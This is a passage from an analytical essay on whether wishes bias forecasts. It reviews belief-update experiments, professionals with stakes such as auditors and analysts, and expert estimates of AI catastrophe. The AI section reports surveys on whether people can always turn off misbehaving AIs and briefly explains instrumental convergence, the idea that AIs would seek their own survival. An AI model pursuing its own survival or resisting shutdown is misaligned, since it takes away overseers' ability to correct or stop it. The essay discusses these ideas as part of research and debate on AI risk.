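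Garrett and Sharot blame the choice of events. Most had low rates, and when the true rate is 20 percent, a person can guess up to 80 points too high but only 20 points too low. Larger errors leave more room for revision, so people will seem to respond more to rates lower than they expected. Garrett and Sharot simulated people who gave random first estimates and then moved a random distance toward the true rate. With the rates Shah and colleagues used, the simulated people appeared optimistic about unpleasant events and pessimistic about pleasant ones in every run.

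For a fairer test, they asked 227 people which everyday events had happened to them in the past month and chose events whose rates centered on 50 percent. Another 142 people then estimated their own chances for the coming month, saw the rates and estimated again. The average revisions, in percentage points, were:

| Type of event | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | 10.7 | 6.6 |
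| Pleasant | 8.7 | 7.8 |

People revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news for both kinds of event. Both differences were significant, but the one for pleasant events was under a point. A preference for good news of about 2.5 points, combined with a general tendency to lower estimates about 1.5 points more than raise them, would produce both differences.

These results also don't rule out rational updating. The participants did not estimate the average rates, so nobody can calculate how much they should have revised their estimates of their own chances. Suppose a woman thinks her odds of pleasant events are twice the average and her odds of unpleasant ones are half the average. If she believed the average rate of an event was 30 or 70 percent and learns that it is 50 percent, then by Bayes's rule her estimate of her own chances should change by 20.5 percentage points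 when the news is good and 15.7 when it is bad, for both kinds of event. This revision would be correct even if she was too optimistic about herself to begin with.

### Events that nobody wants or fears

If the asymmetry comes from a wish, it should disappear for events that people don't care about. Burton, Harris and colleagues tested this in *Optimism where there is none* (2022), using three preregistered experiments with 300 people. People still revised their estimates asymmetrically, although the results varied between samples and methods of analysis. Burton and colleagues conclude that the task can produce apparent optimism without any motive.

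Garrett and Sharot (2023) object in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* that the average rate in these experiments was again close to 30 percent on a scale from 0 to 100, and that each person judged only about seven neutral events in each direction. They also criticize the main statistical model for treating repeated answers from the same person as more independent than they were.

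Burton and colleagues left a fourth experiment, with 200 people, out of their pooled results. When all four experiments are pooled, one of the four additional analyses that Garrett and Sharot checked still shows a clear asymmetry (p = 0.001). The other three narrowly miss significance (p = 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07). Garrett and Sharot count those three as failures, but results so close to the threshold are poor evidence that there was no asymmetry. A better reason to doubt the asymmetry is that only the first experiment showed it consistently.

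Garrett and Sharot then ran their own version with 100 people and 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. As in the original task, the rates were between 10 and 70 percent, and people could give answers from 3 to 77 percent. Using the original method of analysis, they found no significant difference between how people responded to rates that were higher than expected and rates that were lower (p = 0.67). Three other analyses did show significant differences. According to Garrett and Sharot, two were in the opposite direction to the effect Burton and colleagues reported, and one was in the same direction.

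The replication is good evidence that balancing the set of events removes most of the asymmetry for neutral events, at least by the original measure. An optimistic asymmetry for misfortunes is therefore harder to dismiss when the events are balanced in the same way. The replication also supports part of the criticism, because the result depended on the method of analysis even though participants had no preferred outcome.

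Both sides agree that a lopsided set of events can create false optimism. Sharot and colleagues limited this risk in 2011 by using the narrower scale. The errors people made before good and bad news still differed somewhat in size, a difference that was close to significant (p of about 0.08). The steeper slope for good news remained when the researchers controlled for the true rates, but that does not answer the objection about how people see themselves.

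Engelmann and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the task does not experimentally vary what people want. Whether participants receive good or bad news depends on their own first estimates, and people who guess high may differ from people who guess low in how much they know or how sure they are. Experiments of other kinds have not settled the question either. When the news concerned people's view of themselves, Möbius and colleagues found an asymmetry that Bayes's rule could not explain, but later results have been mixed, and Barron found no asymmetry for monetary prizes.

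In the 2011 brain scans, activity in part of the right frontal cortex tracked the gap between people's estimates and the bad news less closely in those who scored high on an optimism questionnaire. This might show how the brain handles bad news, but it cannot show whether people were irrational, because that depends on how much they should have revised their estimates given what they knew.

### Treating a feeling as evidence

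Some researchers think the belief update task reveals irrational optimism, while others attribute its results to rational updating or a statistical flaw. In *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking Are Compatible*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) propose that people's beliefs do move toward their wishes, and that this can happen through correct use of Bayes's rule.

In Melnikoff and Strohminger's model, once a person adopts a goal, events on the way to it feel good or bad, and sometimes better or worse than she expected. They call the difference between the expected and actual feeling an affective prediction error, and propose that people treat it as information about the world. Because the feeling depends on the goal, the error tends to support the conclusion that suits the goal. Two groups with the same initial beliefs but different goals can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same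 evidence.

For example, suppose a coin toss assigns one law student to argue that a defendant is guilty and another to argue that he is innocent. Both start out thinking the chance of guilt is 50 percent, and both read a witness statement that favors neither side. Each notices a detail that helps her case and feels better than she expected. If each believes that such a feeling is 1.5 times as likely when her side is right as when it is wrong, she uses Bayes's rule to multiply the odds that her side is right by 1.5. The student arguing for guilt now puts its chance at 60 percent, and her opponent puts it at 40 percent.

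An observer who knew only about the witness statement would say that both students had reasoned badly, because the statement gave them no reason to change their minds. The model adds a piece of private evidence that the observer cannot see.

Melnikoff and Strohminger tested the model in five experiments and found that affective prediction errors moved people's beliefs in the direction of their desires. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking Are Compatible"*, call the evidence compelling but had trouble reproducing the calculations from the published files:

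| Experiment | Outcome of the attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | fully reproduced, after Borghi and Shankar rewrote part of the incomplete code |
| 3 | partly reproduced |
| 4 | not reproduced, because the data and code were missing |
| 5 | partly reproduced, from files that seem to have carried the label "Experiment 4" |

Borghi and Shankar also put back the participants whom Melnikoff and Strohminger had excluded from the first three experiments for failing attention checks, and the findings held. The gaps are in record-keeping and do not suggest that the results are wrong. But reanalyzing the same data cannot show whether new participants would behave the same way.

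### Moving toward a wish and reasoning badly

The students' calculations are correct only if their feelings are evidence of guilt, meaning that they occur more often when the defendant is guilty. If a student would have been just as pleased by a useful detail had the defendant been innocent, the correct likelihood ratio is 1, and she should have stayed at 50 percent. She applied Bayes's rule correctly but started from a false belief about what her feelings indicate.

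Whether that makes her irrational depends on what she could have known. A feeling that things are going better than expected is often a reasonable sign that they are, and a person may not notice that her goal produced the feeling. The law student has less of an excuse, because she knows that a coin toss decided her side and that her opponent probably feels the same way about the opposite conclusion.

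*An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* describes simulated agents that revise their beliefs by consistent rules but respond more to good news than to bad. Any fault lies in their starting assumption, which is that what they observe favors good outcomes.

Researchers can show that a wish changed someone's belief by assigning wishes at random, as in the marked-card experiments. To show that the person reasoned badly, they must also know what she believed beforehand, what evidence she had, including her own feelings, and how much weight that evidence deserved. The belief update task does not vary what people wish for, and its original version did not ask about enough of their beliefs for researchers to judge their reasoning.

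For someone relying on a forecast, how much a wish shifted it matters more than whether the shift was irrational. If a judge asked the two law students for the probability of guilt, their answers would differ by 20 points because a coin toss had put them on opposite sides. The judge would have good reason to correct for their sides even if both students had followed Bayes's rule exactly.

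## Professionals with something at stake

The law students in that example were beginners, and their sides were assigned by coin toss. Professional forecasters know their subject and have a reputation to protect, which might keep their wishes out of their estimates. But professionals may also have more to gain or lose, either from the outcome, like a fund manager whose bonus depends on share prices, or from what they report, like an auditor who will lose a client by giving an unwelcome opinion.

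### Fund managers and oil explorers

Olsen (1997), in *Desirability Bias Among Professional Investment Managers*, studied practicing managers in the United States and Taiwan to test finance academics' long-standing claim that financial markets are among the least biased in existence. He concluded that the managers show desirability bias. But Krizan and Windschitl count his result only as a link between preferences and expectations. The forecasts may have come first, since a manager who expects interest rates to fall may buy bonds and then hope that she is right.

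Petroleum explorers, who judge where to drill for oil and gas, also have a stake in the outcome. In *Forecasting Abilities of Individual Petroleum Explorers* (2020), Milkov analyzed a survey of 104 of them, who gave 7,068 answers about eleven planned wells and about themselves. Most had a master's degree or doctorate and more than 16 years in the industry. They estimated each well's probability of success and made discrete predictions, which were on average only slightly better than random guesses.

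Park and colleagues point out that many of these experts predicted success for wells they had given less than a 30 percent chance. An explorer who puts the chance at 25 percent should predict failure, because by her own estimate that prediction has a 75 percent chance of being right. So experienced professionals, like the students who watched the basketball game, can make predictions that are more optimistic than their own probability estimates justify.

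Milkov's survey does not show that desire caused the gap, because he did not vary what the explorers wanted. Some may have sometimes named the less likely outcome for variety, as people do when predicting cards. Others may have meant that a well was worth drilling, which can be true with a 25 percent chance of success if one discovery would pay for several dry holes.

Having a stake does seem to have mattered in one result. Explorers who had proposed a prospect themselves, or had evaluated a company's private data about it, made worse forecasts on average than those who saw only public information. But their forecasts may have been worse without being more hopeful, and Milkov calls his findings preliminary because many of them come from small datasets.

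Explorers also make mistakes that don't come from what they want to be true. In *Integrate instead of ignoring*, Milkov (2017) examined 25 wells that Lundin Petroleum drilled off Norway between 2011 and 2015 and found base rate neglect, which means judging a prospect by its own features and ignoring how often similar wells succeed. This can explain why an explorer's probability is wrong, but not why she would predict success after giving a probability of 25 percent, since an estimate that low should lead her to predict failure even if it is mistaken.

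Stated probabilities in this industry can even be too low. In *Critical Comparison of Pre-drill Assessments and Drilling Outcomes Using Open Source Data* (2021), Milkov collected public data on 390 prospects and wells in Mexico from 21 companies. Of the 61 wells with available results, 59 percent succeeded, while the average stated probability of success was 37 percent. Companies tend to drill their most promising prospects, so comparing drilled wells with all prospects would exaggerate the gap. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the companies' hopes raised their probabilities.

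### Economists and analysts with a party

Supporters of a political party usually want the economy to do well when their party is in power. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) tested whether economists' party affiliations affect their forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey. The newspaper publishes each economist's name, so the researchers could work out many of their affiliations. They used political donations, voter registration and employment history, according to Wake Forest University's *New study reveals top economists’ partisanship may affect Gross Domestic Product growth* (2025). The sample had more than 300 economists at major banks, consulting firms and universities, Lakdawala writes in an article about the study.

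The data run from 1986 to 2023, and the presidency changed party five times in those years, so Kay and colleagues could compare Republican and Democratic economists' forecasts of the same economy under presidents of both parties. Republicans' growth forecasts were 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, relative to Democrats', when a Republican held office. General optimism among Republican economists would not explain this difference, because it would raise their forecasts whoever was president. Their forecasts were also less accurate under Republican presidents.

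That is a sizable gap for an economy that usually grows by 2 or 3 percent a year, but wishful thinking may not be the cause. Kay and colleagues found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate. They infer that Republican and Democratic economists disagree about what tax cuts do. An economist who overestimates how much tax cuts raise growth will forecast too much growth under a president who favors them, even if she doesn't care who is president.

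The economists' forecasts of unemployment, inflation and interest rates showed no such gap. This counts somewhat against wishful thinking, because a partisan should want low unemployment under her own president as much as she wants growth. Kay and colleagues' explanation is that growth figures are less certain, so forecasters rely more on what they already believed. But the experiments with electric shocks and price charts suggest that wishes also have the most effect when the evidence is unclear, so the pattern fits wishful thinking too.

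*Forecasting in a Polarized World* (Duchin and Lee, 2026) used voter records to identify the party of financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for investors, and of the chief executives whose companies they covered. Analysts from a different party than the chief executive forecast earnings about 9 to 10 percent lower than analysts from the same party. Their errors were also 12 to 15 percent larger, so their lower forecasts did not correct for excess optimism among the other analysts.

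The study's main strength is how it separates politics from other reasons why analysts disagree:

- **Same company, different analysts.** Duchin and Lee compared analysts from both parties who covered one company at the same time, so the company's real prospects could not explain the gap.
- **Same analyst, different companies.** An analyst was more pessimistic about companies whose chief executives belonged to the other party, so a gloomy temperament could not explain it either.
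- **Changes of chief executive.** Analysts became more pessimistic when a company appointed someone from the opposite party. The party of the previous chief executive had no significant effect.

These comparisons are good evidence that a political mismatch causes gloomier forecasts, but they do not show that the analysts wanted the companies to do badly. Duchin and Lee analyzed calls in which chief executives discuss earnings with analysts, and found that analysts interpret what they hear through their own political views about the economy. This can happen even when an analyst doesn't know the chief executive's party, and so can't want the company to do badly because of it. Both studies are therefore better evidence that professionals' prior beliefs affect their forecasts than that their desires do.

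### Auditors who work for one side

Some professionals have a stake in the number they state, and the closest experiments on this concern auditing. A company chooses and pays the auditor who checks its accounts, so an auditor who objects too often may lose the work. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals in this position are often unaware of how far the conflict has compromised them.

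*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) began with a study of 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each read five cases for which the accounting rules had no clear answer. In one, a company paid $200 million for a money-losing football team and then recorded $212 million of goodwill, an asset representing the value of a business beyond what it owns. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor.

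Excluding nine auditors who withdrew their answers, those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference was significant (p = 0.04), with an odds ratio of about 1.5. The company group also valued the items somewhat more favorably, but that difference was not significant. Years of experience had no effect on either result.

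The auditors had reason to guard against bias. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". A single line about an imaginary employer still affected their answers. But the experiment cannot show which group was biased. Auditors working for the investor may have been deliberately strict, because an investor loses more from flattering accounts than from harsh ones.

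### Private estimates that stayed biased

Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out whether people believe what they say for a client. Each had 112 participants, members of the public mostly in their twenties, in groups of four. In each group, they assigned one person to be the buyer of a company, one to be the seller, and the other two to be their agents. Everyone read the same information about the company.

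The buyer and seller first stated publicly what the company was worth. Their agents then endorsed the figure or suggested changes, and named the most a buyer should pay and the least a seller should accept. Finally, each agent wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. Agents were asked to be as impartial as they could, and would earn an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million.

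An agent who had only been playing a part could now drop it and earn the money. The private valuations nevertheless differed greatly by side:

| Experiment | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents | Actual gap | Gap that agents thought their roles had caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of pay | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $7.8 million | $1.0 million |
| Different personal ties | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $5.2 million | $1.8 million |

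In the experiment on pay, the average answers on both sides were too far from $14 million to earn the $3. The gap between the two sides' averages equals a Hedges's g of about 1.2, compared with an average of 0.20 for likelihood judgments about realistic events in the 2007 meta-analysis.

The last column shows that agents knew their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. They were also overconfident. In the experiment on personal ties, they could double their reward by betting correctly that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Of the agents, 57 percent took the bet, but only 25 percent were close enough to win.

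Moore and colleagues had expected money to strengthen the bias. They paid some agents a fixed $9, some according to the sale price, and some whatever "future business" the client chose to give them afterward. Agents paid by the sale price had a stake in the outcome, and those hoping for future business had a stake in pleasing the client. Agents on a fixed fee had neither stake, yet their private valuations also favored their clients, and the size of the bias did not differ significantly between the groups. But with only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

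Personal ties made no statistically significant difference either. Agents who never met their clients leaned toward them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for agents who sat beside theirs (p = 0.11).

### Did the agents want what they estimated?

If pay made no difference, the gap between the two sides may come from arguing for a client rather than from any wish. An agent who has just listed reasons why a company is worth a lot will remember those reasons more easily when she tries to be impartial. She may also want her private answer to agree with what she said in public. Agents had already seen their clients' figures, and staying close to them may explain some of the gap but not all of it, because a significant difference remained after Moore and colleagues took those figures into account.

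The experiments are therefore not a clean test of desirability bias, but they resemble a paid expert's situation more closely than a card game does. A card player knows the odds, has nobody to please and soon sees whether she was right. The agents had to interpret ambiguous facts, knew which answer their client would prefer, and gave a figure in public before considering what they really thought. No later event would show what the company was worth, although the agents knew that the researchers would compare their private figures with the professors' valuation.

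The agents differed from real experts in ways that could make their bias larger or smaller than that of experts. They had no training in valuing companies and could not lose a license or face a lawsuit. They also had only a few dollars at stake and a client they had known for less than a day, while an expert may defend the same position for years.

### Employers who gain from a number

Field studies of people whose employers prefer a certain answer are harder to interpret, because people choose their employers. *Fifty Shades of QE* compares papers by central bank researchers and by academics on quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. The central bank papers report larger effects on output and inflation and describe the results in more positive language. Central bankers who found larger effects on output went on to have better careers.

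That looks as if researchers were rewarded for convenient estimates, and a survey found that bank managers are substantially involved in producing the research. But economists who already believe in the policy may be more likely to join a central bank, and the researchers with the best careers may have been better at detecting real effects. The researchers were also estimating what a policy had done, not making forecasts.

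Oil companies' production forecasts raise a similar problem. *Field features do not explain greenfield production forecasting bias* compares what new Norwegian oil fields produced with 71 forecasts that companies made when they approved the fields. The forecasts were too optimistic, and features of the fields, such as the size of their reserves, did not explain why. According to *Production Forecasting* (2020), other researchers have found the same optimism around the world. People who want a field approved have an interest in a high forecast.

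Selection alone could also cause approved projects to fall short of their forecasts. Suppose two fields each hold 100 million barrels, and unbiased engineers estimate 80 million for one and 120 million for the other. A company that can afford only one will pick the field with the higher estimate and get less oil than it expected.

Brokerage firms earn commissions when clients trade, and Lehmer, Lourie and Shanthikumar (2019), in *Broker Trading Volume*, found that analysts with more optimistic earnings forecasts brought their firms more trading, as did analysts with more accurate ones. Firms therefore have a reason to want both optimism and accuracy. *Common Ownership and Analyst Forecasts* examines cases where the same investors owned large stakes in a brokerage and in a company that its analysts covered. Forecasts were more accurate in these cases, probably because the analysts had better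 information, and the study did not find the bias expected from a conflict of interest.

A stake in the number can also change what forecasters publish without changing what they believe. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found that professional forecasters react too strongly to information that only they have and too weakly to information that everyone has. A forecaster who wants to stand out has a reason to do this. Forecasts made without the same strategic incentives did not show the pattern, which suggests that the incentives distorted the published figures but not the forecasters' beliefs. Moore's agents, by contrast, stayed biased when they had a reason to be honest. Someone who sees only an expert's public estimate cannot tell whether the expert's belief is biased or only the published number.

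### Feedback, scoring and the choice of client

Experience alone seems to help little. In Milkov's survey, more experienced explorers made only slightly better predictions, and football fans stayed optimistic through a whole season of results. Public scoring has not removed the partisan gaps either. Companies report their earnings several times a year, and anyone can compare a named economist's growth forecast with the official figure, but the gaps appear in decades of such forecasts. The gaps might have been larger without the scoring. Neither study can rule this out, because neither had a comparison group whose forecasts nobody could check.

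A dramatic failure can have more effect. Song found in *The Spillover Effect of Analysts Learning after Forced CEO Departures* that analysts who covered a company that forced out its chief executive issued less optimistic forecasts in the following quarter. They also became less optimistic about other companies that the departure did not affect. Song considers this an overcorrection, so feedback of this kind can lower a forecast without making it more accurate.

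Changing whom the expert answers to has better experimental support. *Realigning Auditors' Accountability* varied whether a manager or an independent third party hired the auditor. Auditors did significantly better work when the third party hired them and told them they were working on the investors' behalf, even though it picked them at random. The audits improved further when the third party took auditors' past accuracy into account in hiring.

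Ethical Systems' *Ameliorating Conflicts of Interest and Corruption in Auditing* describes a two-year field experiment on the same problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants must hire auditors to measure their pollution. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, while a randomly selected group came under an arrangement meant to remove the conflict of interest. Ethical Systems says the results show that such reforms work.

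Auditors who understate a plant's pollution may know that their readings are false, so reforms that stop them from lying might not correct a forecast that is sincere but biased. An inspector can also check pollution readings and company accounts soon afterward. Hiring forecasters for their accuracy requires a record of similar forecasts that have already come true or failed, and no such record exists for an event that has never happened, such as an AI catastrophe.

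## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe

Experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ enormously, and there is no record of past forecasts to judge them by. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the probabilities, often called p(doom), that well-known figures have given in public. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.9 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of the danger for decades, gives more than 95 percent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, gives 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives 10 to 25 percent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks the probability is effectively zero, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

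Some of this spread arises because people are answering different questions. Many give no time frame, and "doom" can mean human extinction, a permanent loss of control or something milder. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei estimating the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He included harm that people and governments might do with AI as well as failures of the AI itself. Lists can also give different figures for the same person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, at 50 percent, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts him at 10 to 20 percent.

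Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking everyone the same question. The largest older one is the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Three others are more recent:

- Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts in late 2025. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's anonymous reasons.
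- *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives the answers of 59 people who were about to attend a summit on threats to human existence in early 2026.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts that a standing panel of experts made in May and June 2026.

| Survey | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sandkühler and colleagues | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at any time | median 5%, mean 16% |
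| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* | extinction or permanent loss of human power before 2100, from any cause | median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI with dangerous capabilities causes over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm within five years | mean 21.5% |

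The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also gave a 62 percent probability to an AI event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That figure is high partly because a large financial loss would count. Their estimate for the much larger catastrophe rises from 2 percent in the slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, to 10 percent in the rapid one, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. This difference comes from the assumption about progress, so it doesn't show whether the experts' wishes affected their estimates.

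### What each side has to gain

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks people who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced AI as having a conflict of interest. It calls this an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. These people often own shares, and public alarm could lead to laws that slow their companies, so they have a reason to want low estimates.

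AI safety researchers have the opposite incentive. Their grants and jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously. People on both sides also have reputations to protect. Someone who has spent ten years warning of catastrophe or dismissing the warnings would find it embarrassing to change their mind.

Nearly everyone on both sides of the debate over AI risk wants to survive. An AI executive's company shares would be useless to her if everyone died, but they add little to her wish to survive, and a safety researcher has the same wish. If wanting to avoid a catastrophe makes people think it less likely, it should lower both their estimates, so it cannot easily explain why they disagree.

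Experts may differ more in what they want the probability of catastrophe to be. An engineer at an AI company may want it to be low because she would otherwise have to believe that her work endangers people. A safety researcher may want it to be high enough to justify his choice of career. They can have these wishes even if nobody else hears their estimates. Most of the experiments did not test wishes like these, because they gave people a reason to want a certain card to be drawn, a team to win or a price to rise. The auditing experiments come closer, since participants' private valuations favored the clients they had just represented.

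Company leaders' motives are especially hard to judge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Such a warning seems to go against his financial interest because it could frighten customers and invite regulation, but it could also make his company's technology sound powerful and its leadership sound responsible. Since a critic can find a selfish motive for almost any estimate, finding one is weak evidence that the estimate is biased.

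### Comparing employers

One way to look for bias is to compare people with different stakes. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5 percent both for researchers in universities and for those in industry. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. About 3 percent named a threat to human existence, and the share was similar in universities and industry.

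The two surveys measured different things, so their findings about how worried researchers are can both be true. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day.

Neither survey suggests that working in industry greatly lowers concern. But "industry" includes people at banks, hospitals and carmakers, whose employers would lose little if governments restricted advanced AI. A better test would compare employees who own shares in the leading AI companies with similar researchers who don't.

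Field asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

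In Field's survey, academics and industry staff gave similar answers, but safety researchers gave very different ones. Only ten respondents, about 9 percent of the sample, worked in safety, and most of them came through an AI safety fellowship that also supported the survey. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted took part, and he acknowledges that those interested in safety may have been more likely to answer.

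He found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and others expected it to become an agent that humans might not control. Those who saw it as a tool also wanted more powerful AI sooner. Some experts wanted AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists to be built soon, and others never wanted it built. Those who wanted it soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

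This is a link between what people want and what they expect, and as with voters, either could cause the other. People who want advanced AI soon may persuade themselves that it will be controllable, but people who already think it will be controllable have good reason to want it soon.

Field suggests that many skeptics don't know the arguments. Only 21 percent of participants were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23), but this may be partly because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

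He also randomly assigned participants to read either a warning about AI or other technology or an ordinary news article about AI. The texts had no clear effect on their beliefs. But reading one short text is a weak test of what years of reading might do, and only 87 people, divided among four texts, reached the last part of the survey.

### Beliefs also decide who joins

Safety researchers may give higher estimates of the risk because their work has biased them, but people who already think the risk is high are also more likely to choose that work. Suppose that, before looking for jobs, 80 of 100 graduate students put the risk at 2 percent and the other 20 put it at 30 percent. If 4 of the less worried students and 10 of the more worried ones go into safety, the average estimate will be 22 percent in safety and about 5 percent among everyone else, a gap of about 17 points, even though no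 one has changed their mind.

The same thing can happen when people have no job at stake. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average before the event began. Researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 percent. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, though the wording of the question and more than two years of AI progress may also have contributed.

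One commenter raised a similar objection to the survey of safety leaders, complaining that the organizers had invited people partly for their views and encouraged them to read memos by prominent members of the same community before polling them. An organizer accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people with certain views, but thought many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos.

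Even if safety researchers were more worried than others before they entered the field, the work may have made them more worried still, either for good reasons or because of bias. To separate these effects, researchers could ask students for their estimates before they choose a career and again several years later. They could also compare applicants who narrowly won a place in a safety program with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have started with similar beliefs.

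Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, are another useful comparison because most presumably don't depend on AI for their careers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and its later survey on major risks asked experts, superforecasters and the public about AI's benefits and harms:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
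|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive overall effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance of an AI event by 2050 that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Experts were more hopeful than the public about AI's overall effect, but they also thought a serious accident was more likely. A simple wish to promote AI, or to warn people about it, would not easily explain both answers. Superforecasters differed from the public in the same directions and by a larger margin, so a career in AI isn't needed to explain the experts' views.

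In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The experts may have given a higher estimate because they knew more, had more at stake, or had chosen the field out of worry about AI.

### Do forecasters expect AI in their own lifetimes?

The clearest test of wishful thinking in AI forecasts concerns when advanced AI will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous. According to the Maes–Garreau law, people tend to predict that an exciting technology will arrive just before they would otherwise die. Someone who hopes the technology will save her from death, for example, might predict the latest date that would still help her.

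AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts how Pattie Maes looked at public predictions of when people could copy their minds onto computers and found that the predicted dates matched the years when the forecasters would turn seventy. But nobody kept the data, so other researchers cannot check the result.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for the same pattern in a database of 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities, and found no evidence of it. *AI timeline predictions* gives the figures for 37 predictions, of which six (16 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Chance would produce about the same share if the dates were spread evenly over 60 years.

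AI Impacts reports a second test, which compared forecasters' ages with how many years away they thought AI was. If everyone expected AI just before dying at 80, a 30-year-old would say about 50 years and a 60-year-old about 20, so the correlation would be strongly negative. The actual correlation was −0.017, almost exactly zero.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of 15 to 25 years were the most common. Such a date is near enough to attract interest but distant enough that the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong. The pattern could also reflect an honest and widely shared misjudgment of how hard the problem is.

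The paper also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, but this turned out to be wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the conclusion to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The comparison between experts and others is separate from the question of lifetimes.

These tests are good evidence against a strong, general tendency among forecasters to expect AI just in time for them to see it, but weaker evidence against other kinds of wishful thinking. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from death, whereas copying a mind might. Some forecasters may also dread AI and hope it arrives after they die, which could cancel out the optimism of those who look forward to it.

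AI Impacts suggests also checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. The survey of safety leaders allows a rough version of this test. Those who expected advanced AI sooner gave higher estimates of existential risk, with a correlation of −0.25 between the expected year and the risk. Wishful thinking should have led the most worried people to expect AI later. However, the correlation is only borderline significant with 59 people, and they could also reasonably think an earlier arrival is riskier because it leaves less time to prepare.

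### Suspicion of the surveyors

Critics have also suspected the people who run the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, had received money from organizations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

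Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people worried about extinction. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, and complained that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the survey had not included researchers from the main conferences on AI ethics.

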